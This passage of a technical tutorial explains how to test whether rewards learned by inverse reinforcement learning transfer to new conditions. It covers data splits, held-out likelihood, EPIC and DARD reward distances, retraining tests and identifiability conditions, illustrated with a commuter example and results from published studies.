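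Differences between the columns are harder to interpret, because the test clips and training sizes both differ. For standing, ImpedanceMimic's force correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.64 when the activity is withheld, but withholding standing surely didn't improve the policy. In the seen-subject test, 343 of the 387 standing clips come from the dataset of 49 people who only stand, and the withheld-activity test excludes all of them. A separate model that predicts forces directly from the motion also improved, from 0.75 to 0.85, which suggests that the remaining clips are easier. Scoring the seen-subject policy on only the other 44 clips would have made the comparison fairer.

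Walking shows the largest drop, from 0.98 to 0.66. Withholding it leaves at most 4,379 clips for training, about a third fewer than in the seen-subject split, whereas withholding jumping leaves up to 8,156. Some of the drop may come from having less data. Jammot and Özdil also found that without walking in its training data, the policy times its changes in ankle damping correctly but supplies only 46% of the usual stiffening when the foot pushes off. That looks like a real failure to transfer, though its size is uncertain.

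The number of test clips also overstates the evidence. Of the 2,351 walking clips in the withheld-activity test, 1,979 come from twelve people who appear in the policy's training data only in 68 clips of standing. Clip lengths vary too, with a median of about 10 seconds for walking and 2.1 seconds for sideways movement, so equal numbers of clips would not contain equal amounts of data.

The seen-subject test is the easiest of the three, and probably easier than its name suggests. Most people in one of the walking datasets each contributed 97 clips from four recordings. Withholding 19 of those clips at random means that nearly every test clip comes from a recording that also supplied training clips. Withholding whole recordings would have tested the policy on new performances by the same people.

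### Faults in a tidy split

A split can follow all these rules and still contain test demonstrations that barely differ from the training data. A useful check is whether simple copying succeeds on the test. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful sequence of actions in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and replayed it unchanged from 100 new starting positions. The replays scored −104.87 on average, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, they looked up the most similar state in the training data and copied the expert's action, which scored 3,530 against the expert's 3,536. When copying works this well, a high test score is no evidence that a method has learned what the expert was trying to do.

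Actions can also differ in name but have the same effect. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built Headless-AD, a model that adapts to actions absent from its training. In one of their tests, an agent searches a grid for a goal. Each action is a sequence of three steps, each up, down, left, right or stay, which gives 125 actions. They randomly assigned 50 to training and 75 to testing. But "up, stay, stay" and "up, left, right" end on the same cell. Away from the walls, the 125 actions lead to only 25 different cells, so on average about 85% of the test actions end on the same cell as some training action.

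Sinii and colleagues recognised this and ran an alternative split. They trained on actions that move the agent zero, one or three cells and tested on those that move it two, so no test action could share an endpoint with a training action. Performance dropped slightly but stayed far above chance, so the overlap had not produced the original result. (Actions with the same endpoint weren't fully interchangeable anyway, because passing through the goal on the way also counted.)

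The commuter's reward depends only on minutes and traffic lights, so two drives through different streets are effectively duplicates if both take 16 minutes and pass 8 lights, and if their alternative routes match in the same way. A search for duplicates should therefore compare the features that the learned reward uses and the choices that were available, as well as the streets.

A table of conditions against drivers, dates and places will usually show when two factors change together. For example, if one person made all the hurried drives, holding out those drives also holds out that driver. The best solution is to record more drives. If that isn't possible, researchers can remove the affected drives from the test, as Jammot and Özdil did, or narrow the claim to hurried driving by a new driver.

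A final check adapts the label-permutation test that Baygin and colleagues recommend. It shuffles the style labels among the 100 drives, keeping drives from the same recording session together, and reruns the cross-condition split. The shuffled labels define arbitrary groups, so withholding one group should give about the same score as the mixed split. If a clear difference persists over several shuffles, it comes from how the splits were built.

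## Choosing what to score

After splitting the data, researchers have to choose a measure of how well a reward accounts for the withheld drives. The measures below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, from those that need little more than the recordings to one that involves training a new policy. Each can give misleading results in a different way when the test condition differs from the training conditions.

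### Held-out log-likelihood

The maximum-entropy model gives every available route a probability, so an obvious score is the average log-probability of the N withheld drives:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [w · f(τᵢ) − log Zᵢ]

To compute Zᵢ for drive i, researchers need to know which routes were open to the driver. If the model gives each recorded route a probability of 60%, the score is log 0.6, or −0.51. Scores closer to zero are better.

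Raw scores from two conditions are not comparable. A driver with ten possible routes is harder to predict than a driver with two, even if the learned reward is equally accurate for both. Drivers also differ in how consistent they are. The best possible average score is −0.33 for a commuter who takes the bypass on 90% of mornings and −0.69 for one who tosses a coin between two routes.

The normalised score allows for both differences by placing the result between two reference points:

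normalised score = (score − uniform-choice score) / (own-condition-reward score − uniform-choice score)

The uniform-choice score comes from giving every option the same probability. Researchers fit the own-condition reward to training demonstrations from the test condition and score it on the same withheld drives. A normalised score of 0 matches uniform guessing, and a score of 1 matches the own-condition reward. Suppose calm drivers had two routes to choose from and hurried drivers had ten. The table gives the probability of each recorded route, and its logarithm, under three models.

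| Test condition | Learned reward | Own-condition reward | Uniform choice | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60%, −0.51 | 80%, −0.22 | 50%, −0.69 | 0.39 |
| Hurried | 30%, −1.20 | 40%, −0.92 | 10%, −2.30 | 0.79 |

The learned reward's raw scores are much worse on hurried drives, but it does twice as well on them relative to what is attainable.

If drivers choose almost at random, even the own-condition reward predicts barely better than guessing, so the denominator is close to zero and small errors produce huge normalised scores. An own-condition reward fitted to only a few drives predicts less well, so scores above 1 are possible. Researchers also need to use one definition of "uniform" throughout, because choosing evenly among complete routes gives different probabilities from choosing evenly at each junction.

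Normalising doesn't distinguish errors about drivers' preferences from errors about how consistently they act on them, either. Hurried drivers might weigh minutes against traffic lights exactly as calm drivers do but pick the better route more reliably. A reward fitted to calm drives would then lose points on hurried drives, although a planner using it would choose the right routes.

### Feature counts and rankings

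A second measure compares the withheld drives with the model's predictions one feature at a time:

Δₖ = observed average of feature k − expected average of feature k on the same trips

Comparing the average features of the withheld drives with those the model expects requires a planner that can compute the expected averages. The differences are in units such as minutes and traffic lights, which helps to locate the error. For the maximum-entropy model, they are also the gradient of the held-out log-likelihood, so if they are all zero, no other weights would fit the withheld drives better. Errors can still cancel between trips. Combining the differences into a single total also requires a common scale, since ten extra miles and ten extra bridges are not equally serious.

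Ranking scores are simpler because they don't require Z or a planner, but someone has to supply alternative trajectories to compare with the demonstrations. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward gives the demonstration a higher total than the alternative, with ties counting as half. AUROC is the same share when researchers compare every demonstration with every alternative.

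The three pairs of weights that fitted the old commute equally well show how much the choice of alternatives matters. Suppose that on the new commute, where both routes have 5 lights, the commuter takes the 20-minute route on 80% of mornings and the 26-minute route on the rest. The last two columns compare the chosen route first with the other route and then with a random detour of 60 minutes and 15 lights.

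| Weight per minute, per light | Log-likelihood | Normalised score | Error in expected minutes | Accuracy, other route | Accuracy, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0, −0.37 | −0.69 | 0 | 1.8 | 50% | 100% |
| +0.55, 0 | −2.68 | −10.3 | 4.6 | 20% | 0% |

The second pair looks perfect when the commuter's route is compared with detours, but it is useless for choosing between the two sensible routes. When the comparison is with the other sensible route, no reward can score above 80%, because the commuter sometimes takes the slower route.

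Accuracies from two conditions are therefore hard to compare unless the alternatives come from the same procedure and are about equally hard to tell from the demonstrations. Using calm drives as the alternatives to hurried ones would be worse, since the score would measure how well the reward recognises a driving style. Learned rewards also tend to fail when the options are close. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model for an AI assistant predicted human preferences less well as its own scores for the two options rose.

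### Correlation with a known reward

When researchers know the true reward, as in many simulations, they can add up the true and learned rewards over each trajectory in a set and correlate the totals. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, convert a correlation ρ into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposition.

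Potential-based shaping can distort the result. Shaping adds the same amount to each total if all drives share a start and a destination, so the correlation doesn't change. But if the drives start in different places, the amounts differ and the correlation can take almost any value. In a task with random starting positions, Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that always lead to the same optimal behaviour. A cross-condition split can cause this distortion if the held-out drives start from more varied places than the training drives.

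### Reward distances

Gleave and colleagues' main proposal, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping before it compares rewards. It works on transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′:

1. Choose a distribution of states, a distribution of actions, and a coverage distribution of transitions on which to compare the rewards.
2. Replace each reward R with a standard form, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The average E is over an action A and two independently drawn states S and S′.
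3. Correlate the standard forms of the two rewards over the coverage distribution.
4. Convert the correlation into a distance with the formula above.

A small example of step 2 has two junctions, one action, γ = 0.5 and a true reward of zero everywhere. Shaping with Φ = 0 at the first junction and Φ = 1 at the second creates a bonus of 0.5 for moving from the first to the second. If both junctions are equally likely, the three correction terms are −0.375, −0.25 and +0.125. They add up to −0.5, which cancels the bonus.

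The coverage distribution is harder to choose. Gleave and colleagues tested its effect in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They compared the true reward with several learned rewards and with Mirage, a reward they designed to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The first three number columns give the EPIC distance with transitions from random actions, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The last gives the true return of a new policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward gets −5.2.

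| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column. But with expert or random transitions, Mirage looks like the best reward, because expert and random movement rarely reach the bad spot. The mixture does reach it, but in a new problem nobody knows where such a spot might be, so a broad mixture is more likely to reach it but could still miss it.

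Choosing a coverage distribution thus raises the same question as choosing a split. A distance computed on transitions from calm drives is evidence about calm driving, and it can be tiny for a reward that fails on roads only hurried drivers use. The theory has the same limitation. Gleave and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where the loss is the true return given up by optimising the learned reward, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and D is the EPIC distance. K is a factor large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least as high as the probability with which either optimal policy makes each transition. If the distribution omits a transition that one of those policies makes, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

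EPIC also requires a second reward to compare against. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that people learn rewards when they can't write down the true one. For human demonstrations, a sensible substitute for the true reward is the own-condition reward, which is fitted to demonstrations from the held-out condition. A small distance between rewards fitted to calm and hurried drives would suggest that the two styles express similar preferences, though both fits could share a mistake.

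### Impossible transitions

Step 2 of EPIC draws states independently, so it includes transitions that can't happen, such as a car jumping from the driveway to the office in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward has never seen anything like these, so its values for them are arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), changes the standard form to

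R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where a model of the environment generates S′ as a possible successor of s, and S″ as a possible successor of s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are at least close together.

Wulfe and colleagues trained one reward function by regression on a shaped version of the true reward, in a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls. Policies trained on the learned reward did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. Measured on transitions from random actions, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.690 under EPIC, about the distance between two unrelated rewards, and 0.028 under DARD.

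In a second task with a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order. It placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the truth than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although policies trained on them earned 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 don't show how much worse the reward learned from preferences was.

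DARD suits tests that withhold a driver or a driving style but keep the road network the same. If the test changes the road network, previously impossible transitions may matter, and EPIC was designed to include them. DARD also needs an accurate model of the environment. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as happens with short time steps and smooth rewards.

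EPIC and DARD are also hard to apply to recorded data, which contain few of the transitions their formulas use. An agent that moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid can make fewer than 400 transitions, while the formulas use at least 10,000 pairs of states. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured the effect on an EPIC value that should have been constant across 1,000 differently shaped rewards. Its standard deviation was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. They propose a distance with added terms that make better use of the observed transitions. In 28 tests of identifying an agent from its reward, it was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24, often by only a few percentage points.

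Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make a more basic criticism in *STARC*. They prove that the EPIC distance does not bound the loss measured as a share of the range of returns attainable in the environment. Their own distances do bound it, and they remove shaping by using the expected future reward of a fixed policy. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for one of these distances, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous task, however, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should be 0. They attribute this to sampling noise, and the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. When distances are estimated from samples, it is safer to trust their order than their size.

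### The retraining test

In the retraining test, researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it, and measure the policy's true return or task success. The normalised score also applies here, with a random policy as the lower reference point and a policy trained on the own-condition reward as the upper one.

This test can detect errors that offline scores miss, because held-out drives cover only the places people go, but a training algorithm searches for high reward elsewhere too. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set shows that a reward is accurate on one distribution of data, and optimising the reward changes that distribution.

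McKinney and colleagues studied such failures with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons between short clips of movement, using the true reward to label which clip was better. The clips came from a policy, called the sampler, that trained alongside the reward. They then froze each reward and trained five new policies on it from scratch. They varied how long the sampler trained, up to 8 million time steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, and learned ten rewards for each setting.

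Longer training improved the samplers but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good movements, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad movement to good. A new policy needs this information because it starts out moving badly.

In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The samplers rarely entered the other room, and some learned rewards were spuriously high there. With a single neural network as the reward, many new policies did much worse than their samplers, some earning almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler.

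These rewards were learned from preferences, and the effect of longer training did not appear in a simpler grid. But the problem also occurs with adversarial IRL. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies trained alongside the two adversarial IRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, while new policies trained on the same rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Reporting the return of the policy trained alongside a reward is therefore a poor substitute for training a new policy on that reward.

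A bad result from retraining may mean that the training algorithm failed, even though the reward was good, and a good result may not carry over to a new condition. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on that reward correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

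Offline comparisons can also make a learned reward look worse than it is for training policies. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function in a small grid with one goal, and it learned to give reward whenever no goal was visible. In a grid with two goals, its values were quite different from the true rewards, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

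### Offline scores and a real robot

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured how well an offline score predicts success on a real robot arm. The study concerns policies that copy demonstrated actions, not learned rewards, but it also tests whether withheld demonstrations can replace trials on the robot. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket. He scored 82 trained models on 25 withheld demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts by the arm. The withheld demonstrations came from all nine recording batches, so this was a mixed split.

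For each kind of policy, models with lower error on the withheld actions tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between error and success from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often.

Across different kinds of policy at 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. A version of a method called Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The correlation is based on only five points, and the errors cover different lengths of predicted movement, from 24 to 100 steps.

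A fairer comparison is between two pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, which Cowling scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Scoring on withheld demonstrations could not detect this failure, because the person demonstrating always moved the arm.

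Lighting also contributed, because the robot trials took place in dimmer light than the recordings. In brighter light, the Diffusion Policy models started moving in 16 of 50 attempts, up from 2 of 50. Splitting the demonstrations by lighting might have given some warning, though the arm would still have moved in every demonstration.

These results come from one task in one laboratory, but learned rewards can have a similar gap. No recorded drive shows a car that stays parked all morning, so testing on the withheld drives won't reveal a reward that favours parking unless researchers include staying parked among the alternatives.

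### Matching the score to the claim

The right score depends on what the reward will be used for and what data are available in the test condition. Both splits should use the same score, reference points and alternatives.

| Claim about the new condition | Data available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts what people choose | Demonstrations and the options open to each person | Normalised held-out log-likelihood |
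| The reward gives the right balance of time, lights and other features | Demonstrations, measured features and a planner | Difference in feature counts |
| The reward favours good behaviour over specified alternatives | Demonstrations and comparable alternatives | Pairwise accuracy or AUROC |
| The reward orders whole trajectories correctly | A known reward and trajectories with the same start and end | Correlation of total rewards |
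| Two rewards express similar preferences | Both rewards and a broad sample of transitions | EPIC, or DARD if the dynamics are known and stable |
| The reward can train a good policy | A simulator or robot, and a measure of success | Retraining test |

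## Reading the difference between the two scores

The split gap is the mixed-split score minus the cross-condition score, with both measured on the same test condition. A large gap means that training on some demonstrations from that condition helped to predict others. The gap alone is not enough to explain why, and the remedy depends on the cause. The training drivers may need to face more varied choices, the researchers may need more data of the same kind, or the two conditions may need separate rewards.

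### Three cases with the same mixed score

Suppose drivers choose between two routes, on weekdays and at weekends. Two numbers describe each choice: how much time the first route saves and how many traffic lights it avoids. One unit is five minutes or five lights, so (1, −1) means that the first route is five minutes quicker but has five more lights. With only two options, the maximum-entropy model becomes

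P(first route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

where x is the pair of differences and w is the pair of weights. A driver with w = (2, 0) wants to save time and ignores lights. This driver takes a route that is five minutes quicker 88% of the time.

The cross-condition fit uses only weekday choices, and the mixed fit uses weekday and weekend choices. Both are tested on unseen weekend choices. There is enough data for the fitted model to match the drivers' true choice frequencies. If several sets of weights do this equally well, the fitting procedure returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each score is the average log-probability per weekend choice, in nats (natural-logarithm units).

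| Case | Weekday choices | Weekend choices | True weights | Mixed | Cross-condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −0.365 | −0.365 |
| Tied features | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | −0.365 | −0.693 |
| Reversed preference | 1 (time only) | 1 (time only) | 2 on weekdays, −2 at weekends | −0.365 | −1.194 |

With separate features, the weekday choices require w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ − w₂ = 2. Only (2, 0) satisfies both, so fitting to the weekday choices gives the true weights, which predict weekend choices as well as possible.

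With tied features, the quicker weekday route always has fewer lights. The data determine only the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest weights with that sum are (1, 1). At weekends, the quicker route has more lights, so the two weights cancel and the model gives each route a probability of 50%. This gives a score of log 0.5, the same score as random guessing.

In the reversed case, time is the only feature, and weekend drivers prefer the longer drive. The model has a shared weight plus an adjustment for each condition. The mixed fit sets the shared weight to 0 and the adjustments to 2 and −2, which describes both groups perfectly. The weekday fit reaches the required total of 2 by setting the shared weight and the weekday adjustment to 1 each. The weekday data don't affect the weekend adjustment, so it stays at 0. The weekday fit therefore gives the quicker route a probability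 of 73% at weekends, but drivers take that route only 12% of the time. The score is 0.12 × log 0.73 + 0.88 × log 0.27, or −1.194 with unrounded probabilities.

In all three cases, uniform guessing scores −0.693 and the own-condition reward scores −0.365. The normalised score is 0 for guessing and 1 for the own-condition reward. For the learned reward, it is 1 with separate features, 0 with tied features and about −1.5 with a reversed preference. A negative value means the learned reward predicts worse than guessing.

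The mixed split gives a normalised score of 1 every time because its training set contains weekend choices like those in its test set. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the weekday data were sufficient, or even whether the two groups wanted the same thing.

A less flexible model would have revealed the reversed preference. With only the shared weight, fitted to equal numbers of choices from each condition, the mixed fit gives a weight of 0 and scores −0.693. Adding the adjustments raises the mixed score to −0.365 but hides the reversal.

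### Separating the causes

A harder test condition can create a false gap if researchers compare a cross-condition score with a mixed score pooled over all conditions. It can't affect the split gap as defined above, since both of those scores come from the same condition. Suppose that in the separate-features case, weekend routes differ by only half a unit of time. Drivers then take the quicker route 73% of the time, and the best possible weekend score is −0.582, which both splits achieve. But the mixed score, averaged over equal numbers of weekday and weekend choices, is −0.474, so there appears to be a gap of 0.11. Comparing with an own-condition reward avoids this problem, because that reward also scores −0.582 at weekends.

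Overfitting causes a real gap, and more data of the same kind reduces it. With n weekday choices divided equally between (1, 1) and (1, −1), errors in the estimated weights lower the weekend score by about 1/(2n) nats per choice. That is 0.0025 for 200 choices and half as much for 400. One can test for overfitting by refitting the reward with more weekday drives, or with fewer if no more are available, and checking whether the weekend score changes. In the tied-features case, it stays at −0.693 however many weekday drives there are. An overfitted reward will usually also do worse on unseen weekday drives than on those used to fit it.

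Researchers can detect features that never varied separately by changing how the fitting procedure chooses between rewards that fit equally well. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit the weekday choices perfectly, where the two features vary together, but they give the quicker weekend route probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%. This test requires the options available at weekends but no weekend demonstrations. If the reward is a neural network, researchers can train several networks from different random starting values and compare their predictions. Disagreement is a clear warning, but the networks may all share the same bias, so agreement is weaker evidence.

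Fitting a single reward to both conditions, with no adjustments, tests whether preferences differ between them. With tied features, the weights (2, 0) score −0.365 in each condition, so one set of preferences accounts for the demonstrations in both. With a reversed preference, the single reward scores −0.693 in each.

Comparing two separately fitted rewards instead can mislead. In the tied-features case, drivers ignore lights all week, but the weekday reward is (1, 1) and the weekend reward is (1, −1), so drivers seem to avoid lights on weekdays and seek them out at weekends.

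A single reward that fits both conditions doesn't prove that preferences are shared, either. Weekend drivers with weights of (0, −2), who like lights and don't care about time, would choose between the weekend routes exactly as time-savers do. Offering weekend drivers a weekday choice would show which preference they have, because when the difference is (1, 1), time-savers take the first route 88% of the time and drivers who like lights take it 12% of the time.

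Finally, the model of the demonstrator may be wrong. Suppose that in the separate-features case, weekend drivers still care only about time but choose less consistently, as if their weights were (1, 0). They take the quicker route 73% of the time, while the weekday reward predicts 88%. The weekday reward then gets a normalised score of 0.26 on weekend drives, even though it ranks every pair of routes correctly. To test for this, researchers can multiply the weekday reward by a single number, fit that number to some of the weekend drives and score the rescaled reward on the rest. The table shows the normalised weekend scores from this test and from the single shared reward, which is fitted to equal numbers of choices from each condition.

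| Situation at weekends | Weekday reward | Weekday reward, rescaled | One reward for both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder choices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tied features | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed preference | −1.5 | 1 (multiplier −2) | 0 |
| Less consistent drivers | 0.26 | 1 (multiplier 0.5) | 0.85 |

Rescaling also repairs the score for the reversed preference, but only with a negative multiplier, which makes no sense as a measure of consistency. Real data may combine several causes, so all of these tests are worth running.

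A multiplier can't correct for people who are systematically mistaken. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study two standard methods for learning from imperfect demonstrators. One is a maximum-entropy method that gives each demonstrator a consistency level, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each method, they construct datasets in which a weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour is arbitrarily close to optimal, but the method still returns a reward under which the truly optimal behaviour falls short by at least a fixed amount. They don't show that such datasets are common.

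Kim and colleagues' alternative keeps every reward under which each demonstrator comes within a stated distance of optimal, without assuming anything about choice probabilities. If no single reward meets this condition for both weekday and weekend drivers, either the two groups want different things or the stated distances are too small. However, someone has to supply those distances, and an underestimate can exclude the true reward.

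### When the training conditions are sufficient

In the two-route example, researchers can tell in advance whether the weekday choices are enough to determine the prediction. With ample data, those choices determine w · x for every x that is a weighted sum of the weekday differences. The difference (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the separate-features data determine the prediction. No multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, −1), so the tied data don't determine the prediction.

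*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for tasks with many steps. The paper assumes that several experts have the same reward but act in different environments with the same finite sets of states and actions. The environments may differ in how actions lead to new states and in the discount factor. Each expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, as in the maximum-entropy model, and the learner knows each expert's policy exactly.

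One expert leaves a lot undetermined. If the expert's policy is π, every reward of the following form explains it:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the size of the bonus, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum is over all s′. The function v can take any value in each state. The terms with v are potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

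Let Hᵢ be the set of all such changes in environment i, meaning every function v(s) − γᵢ Σ Tᵢ(s′|s, a) v(s′) for some v. These are the harmless changes in that environment. A second expert rules out any change that is harmless in the first environment but not in the second. Every reward that fits the experts in environments 1 and 2 leads to an optimal policy in environment 3 if and only if

H₁ ∩ H₂ ⊆ H₃

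Any change to the reward that is harmless in both training environments must also be harmless in environment 3. Otherwise, some reward fits both experts perfectly but still produces a suboptimal policy there.

For example, the shaped reward's bonus for turning right at the bank was harmless in the old town but not after the street closed. An expert who had driven in another town with the same closure could have ruled out the bonus.

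Rolland and colleagues state the condition in a form that a computer can check. For each action a, let Gᵢ(a) = I − γᵢTᵢ(a), where I is the identity matrix and Tᵢ(a) is the matrix of transition probabilities. The matrix M₁₂ has a row of blocks [G₁(a), G₂(a)] for each action. The matrix M₁₂₃ has two rows of blocks for each action, [G₁(a), G₂(a), 0] and [G₁(a), 0, G₃(a)]. The condition is then

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|

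where |S| is the number of states. This is less demanding than determining the reward itself. The two experts determine the reward up to an added constant only if rank(M₁₂) = 2|S| − 1, in which case it transfers to every environment with the same states and actions.

Varied environments often achieve this. In a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough to determine the reward, one moving randomly 40% of the time and the other 20%. But no number of experts is enough if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does. A driver can't make it rain, so adding a constant to the reward in all rainy states doesn't change any of the driver's decisions.

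A constant that never affects a decision does no harm in a new environment either. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with wind, where the reward could not be determined. Once they had four experts in environments with different wind patterns, the recovered reward produced an optimal policy under other wind patterns too. In a model of a company choosing how much to invest, the matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward, but the transfer condition still held for a third environment with much more volatile productivity.

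Assumptions about the reward can make up for missing variety. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the company's reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined the weights exactly. The assumption is useful only if those are the features the company cares about.

Researchers working from recorded behaviour have to estimate the policies, and often the transition probabilities too. Small errors in the probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues derive a safety margin for the test of whether the reward is determined. The second-smallest singular value of M₁₂, which measures how close the matrix is to having a lower rank, must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Here ε bounds the error in each transition matrix, and |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold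 is about 0.025.

The theorem assumes that all the experts share the same reward, so it applies to splits that withhold an environment but not to splits that withhold a group of people who may have a different reward.

### Choosing informative environments

If researchers can choose where to record demonstrations, they can aim for environments that remove the remaining ambiguity. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule for choosing them. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. A policy's loss under each reward is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under the distribution. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this smallest expected loss is largest.

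For example, in a maze with three goals, the expert always walks to the nearest one, so repeated demonstrations in the same maze never reveal the other two. After demonstrations in three mazes chosen by the rule, the learner had located all three goals and most of the dangerous squares.

If the largest expected loss falls to zero and the learner hasn't excluded the true reward, the average of the remaining rewards leads to an optimal policy in every available environment. A cross-condition test on any of those environments should then succeed. The same calculation could help identify the environment where the current reward is likely to do worst, and withholding that environment would make for a demanding test.

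Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a guarantee about how many demonstrations such a method needs. The learner first visits each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must know how consistently the expert chooses. After enough initial visits, and with a limit on the number of demonstrations per visit, the loss in a new environment P is, with high probability, at most of the order

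d*d / N + g(P)B²

ignoring logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, and d is the number of independent directions in the reward that the available environments can reveal between them. The effective dimension d* also allows for noise in the demonstrations. B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector, and g(P) measures how much the best behaviour in P depends on directions that no available environment reveals.

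The first term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. It doesn't depend on how many environments are available, although having more can lengthen the initial phase. The second term is a bias that further demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce. It vanishes if the available environments reveal every direction that matters in P, which is the counterpart of Rolland and colleagues' condition. With tied features, the weekend predictions depend only on the direction (1, −1). Weekday choices contain no information about that direction, so the whole gap comes from this bias.

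Villin and colleagues tested several methods on small random problems with ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. They measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. They used two kinds of training set, one in which all the environments differed from one another by similar amounts and one in which the differences were uneven. The losses below are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
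|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows show that learned rewards don't always transfer better than policies. With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward did worse in new environments than a copied policy. When the differences between environments were similar, having several environments mattered far more than the rule for choosing among them, but the rule made a considerable difference when the differences were uneven. The method also did slightly better without the initial phase that the proof requires, so the guarantee is probably more conservative than necessary.

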